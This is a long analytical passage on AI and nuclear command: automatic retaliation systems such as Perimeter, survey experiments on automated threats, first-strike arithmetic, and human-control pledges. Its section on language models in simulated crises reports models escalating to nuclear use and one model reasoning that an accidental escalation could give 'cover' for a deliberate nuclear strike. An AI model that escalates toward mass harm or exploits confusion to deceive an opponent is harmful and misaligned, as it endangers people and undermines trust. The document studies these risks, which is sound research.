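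Automatic retaliation can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it before deciding what to do. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, but according to Timoshenko the United States learned of it only in 1993, from one of the system's developers. If so, it could not have deterred American leaders during its first eight years or so, though it could have reassured Soviet generals.

The rival must also believe that the machine is switched on. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that a government could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the rival privately. But a leader would have good reason to announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and the rival would know this. A demonstration could prove that the machine can launch a missile, but not that nobody can switch it off. Describing its sensors in detail might be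 more convincing, but could also help the rival fool or disable them.

Automatic retaliation may deter an adversary who only partly believes in it. Suppose A thinks that B's leader would carry out a threat half the time and that a machine would always carry it out. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the machine is on, A would put the total chance of retaliation at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 per cent.

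Finally, the rival must be able to avoid triggering the machine. A is deterred by the difference between the danger of attacking and the danger of holding back. If the machine would fire in 90 per cent of attacks and never otherwise, A can avoid a 90 per cent chance of retaliation by leaving B alone. If it would also fire by mistake in 20 per cent of crises, restraint lowers the chance by only 70 percentage points. A machine that terrorists could set off would expose A to retaliation for something it couldn't control. The logic fails completely if both sides automate and their triggers conflict, because neither side can then back down.

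### Three experiments on a Russian nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. Their scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other Russian AI launches automatically if the early-warning system detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

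In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version of a Russian nuclear threat. Those who read that the threat was automated, rather than under Putin's control, put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the red line 12.3 percentage points higher on average. They were also more opposed to crossing it: 20 per cent were strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin was in control. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

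The first experiment told participants that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment without that wording on about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in support for crossing the red line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. MPs thought Russian nuclear use was about equally likely in both, but support for crossing the red line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. The table compares the automated threat with the threat under Putin's control.

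| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the red line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Significantly lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (about 39% in both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

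Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

The effect on MPs was modest. Nine per cent of 117 is between ten and eleven people, and the preprint of the study reports an average shift of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The preprint also included a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' estimate of nuclear use by about 3.6 points, and automating the threat added only about 0.6 more. On this evidence, a leader who wanted to frighten British MPs would gain more from making a nuclear threat explicit than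 from automating it.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to backfire by making people see Russia as more threatening and want more military spending. The first experiment found no significant effect on either opinion, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already pushed responses close to the limit of the scale.

### What a survey can show about a crisis

The experiments are good evidence of people's first reactions. Members of the public were randomly assigned to a version, and the MPs read the versions in random order, so the automation probably caused the differences in their answers. The experiments are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. A prime minister would have advisers, allies and several days of conflicting intelligence, while respondents had only a short text and their answers had no consequences. Few of the MPs would help to make such a decision,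 and the results may differ in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to NATO.

Respondents were also told as a fact that the machine was on, which removed the hardest problem in making an automated threat, convincing the target that it is automated. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might confirm that Putin had given the order but be unable to tell whether he had kept a way to cancel it. The 12-point increase is therefore better treated as the effect of a threat that the target fully believes is automated. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of doubts about automation to future research.

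The threat also differs from automatic retaliation. In the scenario, Russia has invaded a NATO country and the machine responds to conventional weapons, whereas Perimeter responds to a nuclear attack on its owner. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might help a state with vulnerable forces to deter a nuclear attack, but their experiments didn't test this. If people already expected retaliation for such an attack, the increase might be smaller.

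The researchers' August 2026 article in War on the Rocks says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Their journal article is more careful, calling the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". That description fits the results better, since only the first experiment found significant effects on both measures.

### The break-even test

Even if automation deters some attacks, it may cause more wars than it prevents. If a mistaken nuclear war is as bad as a deliberate one, automation pays only if:

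$$a_0 - a_1 > m_1 - m_0$$

Here *a₀* and *m₀* are the yearly chances of an attack and of a mistaken launch without automation, and *a₁* and *m₁* are the same chances with automation. The left side is the benefit from deterrence and the right side is the added danger.

In the false-alarm example, B had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked each year and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. In 100,000 such years, B would face 100 attacks. Automatic launch on warning would cause 1,000 mistaken launches, compared with 50 if people reviewed the alarms. Removing the reviewers would therefore add 950 mistaken launches and prevent at most 100 attacks, so it would do more harm than good even if the threat of automatic launch deterred every attack.

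The result would change only if a mistaken war were no more than about a tenth as bad as a deliberate one and the machine deterred every attack. A war started by a mistaken launch is unlikely to be that mild, because A would still have most of its forces and would probably use them.

Better warning software would strengthen the case for automatic launch less than one might expect, because human reviewers could use it too. If AI cut false alarms to one every 1,000 years on average, automatic launch would cause 100 mistaken launches in 100,000 years. Human reviewers using the same AI would cause only five, if they still rejected 95 per cent of false alarms. Removing the reviewers would therefore add 95 mistaken launches, and automatic launch would have to deter more than 95 of the 100 attacks to offset them.

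The test also depends on how well B is already protected. If B has submarines that A can't find, the yearly chance of an attack may be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Automation could then prevent at most ten attacks in 100,000 years. States with small or vulnerable forces have the most to gain from automation, but they may also have the least money for reliable sensors.

### A trigger that waits for explosions

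A system that launches only after both a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications may do much better on this test. None of the serious false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 involved an explosion, so none would have triggered such a system. An explosion is also more direct evidence of an attack than a missile warning, which is a prediction that a missile will land.

Barrett describes how such a system could still fail. Leaders must first switch it on. Something such as a meteoroid, a terrorist's nuclear bomb or an attack by a third country must then resemble a nuclear attack, and the officer in the bunker must let the launch go ahead.

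A meteoroid is unlikely to trigger B's system by mistake. About eight a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and in 1990 American satellites detected one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion. If such explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 kilometres of B's capital about every 2,000 years. Suppose B switches its system on for two weeks a year and there is a 1 in 100 chance that communications are down at the time. An explosion near the capital would then coincide with both conditions about once in 5 million years. Requiring the system to detect radioactivity as well would reduce the risk further.

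The risk rises if the two signals are not independent. In a conventional war, cyberattacks might keep B's links down half the time, and the same coincidence would then occur about once in 100,000 years. A terrorist's bomb in the capital could produce both signals by itself. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists explode nuclear weapons near Washington and in the Moscow region during a crisis. The officer in the Russian bunker feels the blast and loses contact with headquarters, but cannot know that the United States was also attacked.

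Suppose that such an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, and that terrorists or a third country would time it for a crisis, when the system was on. A fully automatic system would fire by mistake about ten times in 100,000 years. If officers in a bunker had to approve each launch and refused a quarter of the time, mistaken launches would fall to 7.5. Adding this second system to B's existing arrangements would be worthwhile if it deterred at least eight of the 100 attacks, which is far more plausible than deterring 95.

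The gain could be larger if the system replaced launch on warning. B's reviewers would allow 50 mistaken launches in 100,000 years, and relying on the explosion trigger instead would prevent more than 42 of them. B would lose more silo missiles by waiting, but it would still benefit overall unless its weaker retaliation made attacks over 40 per cent more likely. Barrett describes a similar argument by Bruce Blair, that Dead Hand could be less dangerous than launching on warning. The argument holds only if leaders trust the system enough to wait, because a leader who kept both options would have two ways to start a war by mistake.

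These estimates hold only if the equipment is secure. Perimeter is reportedly a closed network, but Barrett notes that in 2008 a foreign intelligence service got into classified American military systems with an infected flash drive. Knowledge of such attacks could also cause a mistake, because an officer who expected a nuclear strike to begin with a cyberattack might take an ordinary equipment failure as confirmation that a strike had begun.

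The officers would also be a weak safeguard unless they had information of their own. If they saw only an explosion signal and a dead line, they would probably refuse about as often in a real attack as in a false one. They would do better if they had a way to find out whether other cities had been hit, and hours to do it.

### Other ways to secure retaliation

Automatic retaliation addresses the risk that leaders die before giving an order and the risk that their order never arrives. Hardened communications deal with the second problem without giving anyone new authority to launch. According to a Russian report in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, Perimeter's command missiles were part of a larger system of hardened communications. Command aircraft could trail an antenna eight kilometres long, relay aircraft could reach submarines in distant fleets, and some command missiles travelled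 on vehicles that kept moving. In a crisis, three command aircraft would have carried the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, which would also have made it harder to kill all three.

If the leaders do die, somebody else needs authority to act. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The risk of a mistaken launch grows with the number of people who hold that authority. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake in a given year, the total yearly chance would be about 1 in 500, twice B's chance of being attacked. Delegating only during crises would shorten the period of risk, but mistakes are also most likely during crises.

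Sealed orders on submarines, like the British prime minister's letters, give authority to fewer people and allow them more time. A hidden submarine doesn't have to fire within minutes, so its commander can keep trying to make contact. A rival can't know whether the letter orders retaliation, but a 50% chance of retaliation may be enough to deter it. Sealed orders don't help with land-based missiles.

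The table compares these options after the ordinary attack, which leaves B with 30 warheads on land and 50 on submarines. It assumes a 20 per cent chance that the leaders die before giving an order, and a 10 per cent chance that an order fails to arrive, or 5 per cent with hardened communications. It also assumes that sealed orders have an even chance of requiring retaliation, and that commanders with delegated authority order it three-quarters of the time if the leaders are dead.

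| Arrangement | Average warheads ordered to fire, out of 80 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communications | 58 | Dead leaders or broken links prevent retaliation |
| Hardened communications | 61 | Nobody with authority survives to use them |
| Hardened communications and sealed orders | 67 | A submarine commander mistakes lost contact for an attack |
| Hardened communications and delegation | 72 | Someone uses the authority wrongly |
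| Hardened communications and a fully automatic launcher | 76 | Nobody can refuse when the trigger is false |

Full automation adds only four warheads to what delegation achieves, because it matters only when the leaders are dead and the people who replace them would have refused to launch. An attacker deterred by 76 warheads would almost certainly be deterred by 72. Automation would also break with the growing consensus, which Kimball calls necessary but insufficient, that machines must not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. B would do better to spend its money reducing the 20 per cent chance that its leaders die before giving an order, for example by keeping a successor with launch authority away from the capital.

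## Judging whether either side gains by striking first

A leader with nothing to gain from a war may still start one out of fear that the rival is about to. How strong that fear has to be depends on how much the leader's country would lose by striking first compared with being struck first.

### The threshold for striking first

Suppose Country A's leader counts being struck first by Country B as a loss of 100 points. Striking first costs 80, because B would retaliate with its surviving weapons. If A waits and B never attacks, A loses nothing. Striking first is then the smaller loss only if:

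$$p > \frac{F}{S}$$

Here *p* is the chance that B will attack, *F* is the loss from striking first and *S* is the loss from being struck first. If *F* is 80 and *S* is 100, the threshold for *p* is *F*/*S*, or 80 per cent. If autonomous search and targeting reduced B's retaliation enough to lower *F* to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

In a real crisis, a leader's estimate of the chance of attack could fall between these two thresholds. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States raised its alert to DEFCON 2, one step below maximum readiness. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) notes that this was the only time it had done so. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His estimate was for war, not for a Soviet first strike, but a leader who put the chance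 of attack in that range would strike first if the threshold were 20 per cent and wait if it were 80 per cent.

The fall from 80 to 20 assumes that damage rises in proportion to the number of warheads. In the invented attacks on B, AI cut the number of surviving warheads from 80 to an average of 17, roughly the same proportion. But B would probably aim its first few warheads at the largest cities, so 17 might do most of the damage that 80 would. If A's leader counted 17 warheads as a loss of 60, the threshold would fall only to 60 per cent.

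Having vulnerable forces doesn't by itself give a state much reason to strike first. Suppose B could destroy only a few of A's missiles. B's loss would be 100 if A struck first and 95 if B did, because A would retaliate with nearly everything it had left. B would have to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. Striking first does B little good if A can still destroy it, although people often say that a state in B's position must use its weapons or lose them. The most dangerous case is when each side could disarm the other by striking first.

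### How each side's fear raises the other's

A also has to guess how frightened B is. If B seems frightened enough to strike, A has more to fear, and B can work this out. Schelling (1958) examined in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether fears could multiply this way between two players who both reasoned correctly and understood their predicament.

An invented example shows one way they could. Each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons unrelated to fear, such as ambition. Neither knows exactly how much the other side's leader thinks they would lose by striking first. At first, each believes the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. A 10 per cent chance of being attacked wouldn't lead any leader in that range to strike, so each side's estimate stays at 10 per cent.

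Now suppose autonomy has made both sides better at destroying the other's weapons, and the cost of striking first ranges from 0 to 40. A leader who sees a 10 per cent chance of being attacked will strike if the cost is below 10, which is true for a quarter of the range. Each side must therefore raise its estimate of that chance to 10 per cent plus a quarter of the remaining 90, or about 33 per cent. At that level a leader will strike across 81 per cent of the range, so the estimate rises again.

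| Round of reasoning | Chance of attack if first strikes cost 60–100 | Chance of attack if first strikes cost 0–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| First | 10% | 33% |
| Second | 10% | 83% |
| Third | 10% | 100% |

Both leaders end up wanting to strike, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

This result depends on uncertainty. If each side knew that the other would lose exactly 20 by striking first, a 10 per cent fear of attack wouldn't make either strike, and the fear wouldn't grow. A high threshold isn't a complete safeguard. If each side were certain that the other was about to attack, both would strike even at a threshold of 80 per cent, because each would expect to lose 80 by striking first and 100 by waiting.

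### Acting on a belief that may be wrong

B may react long before A can find B's forces. If B's generals believe that AI could locate their launchers, they may disperse them, raise the alert level or let field commanders launch without further orders. These steps calm the crisis if they raise A's threshold for striking first by more than they raise A's fear of attack.

In the table, A really can disarm B at low cost, and most of B's submarines begin in port. The figures are invented.

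| What B does | A's threshold | Chance of attack that A fears | Margin before A would strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Sends its submarines to sea | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Disperses its mobile launchers | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Openly delegates launch authority | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Prepares its silo missiles to launch on warning | 35% | 40% | None, so A strikes |

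Sending submarines to sea works best here because it saves many weapons and doesn't require B to fire them quickly. Dispersing launchers also saves weapons, but A may think B is preparing to use them. Preparing to launch on warning is the most alarming step because B would be ready to attack within minutes, and A couldn't tell whether B meant to wait for a warning. Secret delegation would leave A's threshold and fear unchanged, so it wouldn't deter A, but it would still increase the risk of an unauthorised launch.

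The timing of a step matters as much as which step is taken. A learns nothing from finding most of B's submarines at sea in a crisis if B always keeps them there, but A has reason to worry if B sends them out for the first time in ten years on the day after an ultimatum.

If B is wrong and A can't find B's forces, A's threshold for striking first is still 80 per cent. B's preparations to launch on warning might raise A's fear of attack to 40 per cent, but this is below the threshold, so A would still have no reason to strike. The main danger from B's mistake is then that B's forces could launch on a false alarm.

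A mistake by A could be worse. If A's leader wrongly believed that AI had found all of B's weapons, the leader would use a threshold of 20 per cent when the correct threshold was 80 per cent. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that some new technologies may make leaders overconfident and more likely to take risks in a crisis. Overconfidence would affect the decision as a real advantage would, and the leader would discover the error only in a war.

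Arms reductions can also make a first strike more tempting, even if they would make a war less destructive. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual conclusion about disarmament. Suppose each missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If both sides have 400 missiles and one fires them all at the other's, 200 survive. If a treaty has cut both sides to 100, only 50 survive, which is too few to deter an attack.

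The design of the command network also affects the incentive to strike first. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised networks are efficient but encourage deliberate escalation, since an attacker can gain a lot by disabling a few points. Complicated networks that mix nuclear and other functions raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, because an attack on one function may affect another. B could therefore make a first strike less attractive by spreading out its command network, but it would have to keep the nuclear part separate.

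### When two automated systems react to each other

So far, people have made every decision. Suppose instead that A and B each use software to set the alert level of their forces, from 1 to 5. Both begin at level 1. Whenever one side raises its level, the other side's program goes one level above it. A's sensors then misread B's level as 2. A goes to 3, B to 4 and A to 5, so a single misreading has put A on the highest alert in three moves.

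If the programs only matched each other, A would go to level 2 and B would follow. They would escalate no further, but they would also stay at level 2, because each would keep matching the other. The original mistake would no longer be visible in the data.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this problem. If A's engineers ran their program on recordings of B's past behaviour, it would stop one level above B after each rise, as intended, because the recorded behaviour wouldn't change in response to A's. To find the problem, the engineers would need to know how B's program worked, which B would probably keep secret.

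The speed of escalation determines whether anyone could intervene. If each move took a minute, both sides could be near the top of the escalation ladder before their leaders had met. The same sequence would take most of a day if an officer had to approve each move and took six hours each time, which would leave time for someone to telephone the other side.

People who worry about such interactions often cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. The crash is evidence that automated systems can drive one another to extremes faster than people can follow, even when each is doing what its designers intended, but not that two automated missile forces would start a war. Trading programs are authorised to buy and sell, and they make thousands of small trades that all affect the same prices. There is no evidence that any state lets a program launch nuclear missiles, and a launch is a single enormous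 step. The comparison is closer for lesser actions that governments might automate, such as changing alert levels, jamming radars or moving underwater drones.

Markets also have ways to limit the damage. In 2010 a five-second pause in trading in an important futures contract helped to end the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Governments could imitate the pause by requiring human approval above a certain alert level, but they could not undo a nuclear strike the way exchanges cancel trades.

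### War games about a weakness in nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether fear or confidence is more likely to make people use nuclear weapons. They ran the same war game with 580 people in 115 teams, including at military colleges, universities and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some had both the weapon and the weakness, and the rest had neither.

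In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. No team used nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. This time, 9 per cent of the teams used nuclear weapons, and every team that did so had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams with only the cyber weapon and 11 per cent among those that also had the weakness. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

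Fear of the weakness mostly made players more cautious. In the teams that had only the weakness, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it led to nuclear restraint. No team cited the weakness in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

Confidence in the cyber weapon encouraged attacks. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both the weapon and the weakness. Just over 30 per cent of teams that hadn't received the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its command network, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks. In terms of the threshold, these players seem to have believed that the weapon reduced what they would lose by striking first. The instructions described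 the weapon and the weakness with the same uncertainty, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness.

The weakness did lead some teams to delegate launch authority or automate retaliation. One team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the neighbour about this plan. In the same scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, and many players who used theirs considered it less escalatory than other options. If one of those teams had faced the team that planned to delegate, its cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

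The teams in the game didn't play against each other, and nobody worked out the results of their plans between scenarios. The game therefore shows how people respond to a fixed threat, but it couldn't produce the growing mutual fear that Schelling studied. The players were also a varied group, and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts and 15 per cent as cyber experts.

The restraint may not carry over to a state whose launchers are easy to find, because that state can still fire them first. The cyber weakness, by contrast, threatened a team's ability to launch at all, so it cast doubt on a first strike as well as on retaliation. The low threshold for nuclear use also depended on an unusually powerful weapon. Schneider and her colleagues deliberately chose a worst case, and thought such a weapon unlikely to exist unless a state had a very centralised command network with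 little backup.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let the two sides react to each other but used language models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then independently chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

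Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) saw tactical nuclear use, meaning attacks with nuclear weapons on military targets. The count covers every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, including two that are only threats, which are targeting major cities while demanding surrender and giving a final warning before a strategic strike. On three occasions a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the 20 games may include some with only threats. Commentators have nonetheless repeated the figure as a finding that AI models resort to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crises.

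The table separates the levels. Each model has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | At or above "Limited Nuclear Use", including threats | At or above the threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1, chosen deliberately |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both caused by simulated accidents |

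The game included accidents that moved between 5 and 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both into an all-out attack. Accidents may also have pushed some lesser actions over the threshold for limited nuclear use.

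Nuclear use also looks more common when it is counted by game rather than by choice. The models made about 650 choices. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at or above the limited-use line that came before the last turn of a game, and at most 42 more could have come on the last turns. Such actions therefore made up between 4 and 11 per cent of all choices.

The rules probably encouraged escalation. A side won by gaining territory, and the side that escalated further on a turn gained more of it. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear attacks weakened both sides' armed forces, but damage to a country's cities did not reduce its score. The game therefore left out much of *F*, the harm that retaliation does to a country that strikes first.

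One scenario went further, telling both models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that there was strong evidence the other side was preparing to attack. Anyone who believed this briefing would have a very low threshold for striking first and a high estimate of the danger. Gemini chose an all-out attack by the fourth turn. Claude, however, began a game against Gemini in the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, and wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could trigger the nuclear exchange it was trying to prevent.

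GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It crossed the limited-use line in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The scenarios also differed, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines. Even so, a test with no deadline could have given a misleading impression of how GPT-5.2 would behave in a crisis with one.

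Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. After 268 actions at or above nuclear signalling, the opponent chose a lower level on the next turn 25 per cent of the time. For actions at or above limited nuclear use, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in the appendix. No model chose any of the eight concession options. These results may reflect the scoring as much as the models, because giving way lost territory.

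The accidents also produced the kind of misreading that could make automated systems dangerous. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A model could say publicly that its move was unintended, but some models exploited the confusion instead. Claude once reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide "cover" for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent could see both as parts of one plan.

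*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use when eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered separate questions. Each model read descriptions of 76 crises and chose between no escalation, conventional threats or attacks, and nuclear threats or attacks. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

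The two sets of results are closer than they look. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time and each choice were independent, nearly half of games that long would include at least one nuclear attack. A low rate for single answers is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe when it makes many decisions in one crisis. The number of choices doesn't fully explain Payne's higher rates, which probably also reflect his deadlines and scoring.

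The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether answers also vary with the language in which a model reasons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. But only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game, so the test can't show how models respond to the threat of being struck first.

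The three models Payne tested have since been replaced, and he expected that newer ones might behave differently. No state is known to give such models authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. His results are more relevant to models that might advise a leader, but he didn't test whether a leader would follow their advice. Schneider's players had no AI to advise them and nobody could overrule Payne's models, so neither study tested how teams of people and machines behave under pressure. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental war games to find out.

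### When autonomy could make waiting safer

Autonomy could also make both sides less likely to strike. If it helped B hide its submarines or warned their crews of pursuers, more weapons would survive and A's threshold would rise. Forces that can survive an attack also give their owner time to check whether an alarm is real, because they can still retaliate later. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, favoured forces that didn't have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

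B would have to let A know that B's weapons were well protected. If A wrongly believed it could find them, its threshold for striking first would stay low until it had attacked and discovered its mistake. B could show A that its submarines regularly escaped pursuit in exercises, without revealing where they patrolled.

Better information can calm a crisis by reducing unjustified fear. Suppose A would strike first if it thought the chance of an attack by B had reached 80 per cent, and it currently puts that chance at 30 per cent. AI then combines satellite images and intercepted messages and correctly finds no preparations for an attack, which lowers A's estimate to 5 per cent. The gap between A's estimate and its threshold for striking grows from 50 to 75 percentage points.

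But the same surveillance might also show A where B's launchers are, making a first strike more tempting. If that lowered A's threshold to 20 per cent, the margin would shrink to 15 points, even though A was less afraid of B's intentions than before. Surveillance is more likely to calm both sides if A can count the submarines in port and see whether crews are loading missiles, but can't follow the submarines once they leave.

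## Judging promises to keep humans in control

Country A can count the submarines in Country B's ports, but it can't see whether a person in B's command network would stop a mistaken launch. B can promise that someone would, and several governments have made promises of this kind. Such a promise affects deterrence only if it changes one of the quantities in the earlier calculations, such as the chance that B launches on a false alarm.

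### What a useful pledge has to specify

To judge how far to rely on a pledge, A needs to know which of the eight functions of missile control it covers, which states it binds and how anyone would detect a breach. A also needs to know what "human control" means, especially whether the person in control must have independent information and enough time to refuse.

How much a promise of human control lowers the risk of a mistaken launch depends on what control means. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has automated its launch on warning, and that any officers still in charge would reject only 55 per cent of false alarms. With an average of one false alarm a century, A would put the chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years at about 15 per cent. If B convinced A that it had not automated the launch, the chance would fall to about 13 per cent. If B instead convinced A that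 any officers in charge had separate sensor data and enough time to reject 95 per cent of false alarms, it would fall to about 6 per cent, even if A still suspected automation as much as before.

### The commitments that existed at the end of 2026

The American pledge dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he had suggested such a statement in mid-2021, that Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and that it slipped into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States made a similar statement to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

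The word "informing" makes this the broadest of the national pledges, because it could cover detection, assessment and the preparation of options. But each government decides which actions are "critical", and an officer who reads a program's summary is arguably in the loop. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was now "integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. The pledge is loose enough that he could say this without admitting a breach.

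The pledge's standing was uncertain for a while because the Trump administration decided not to write a new posture review. Kimball (2026) records in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the administration then renewed the pledge in a report to the 2026 NPT conference. It remains a policy that a president could change.

In 2024 Congress added a law that, according to Kimball, makes it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president can't repeal a law alone, so this is harder to abandon than the posture review. However, the principle concerns only what happens after the president decides, so a program could write the entire warning assessment without compromising it.

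Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, says the two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, and he wouldn't call that an agreement. The Singapore research institute RSIS points out that the understanding isn't legally binding and doesn't limit AI in other parts of nuclear command. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, likewise takes the understanding to be about leaders letting a machine judge whether or how to start a nuclear war.

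Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The first version included the sentence on human control from the statement to the NPT conference, but the current one doesn't mention nuclear weapons and gives A no specific information about B's missiles. The United States hasn't withdrawn the declaration, though RSIS found in October 2025 that its principles were getting little attention there.

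In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia affirmed that its president decides on nuclear use and that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the field of nuclear weapons, whatever the progress of technology. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the report, describes this as probably Russia's first such commitment and expresses hope that it will lead to wider agreement. Russia has been less willing to discuss military AI at the United Nations. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that the text left out military uses.

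The General Assembly had adopted its own resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the demand creates no legal duty.

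The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS (2026). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Three of the opponents had made a similar pledge themselves, so a "no" vote is poor evidence that a government plans to automate its launches. The resolution also went further than a promise about one decision, because it covered whole command systems and asked for public policies. The United States objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI. Its delegation warned against "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

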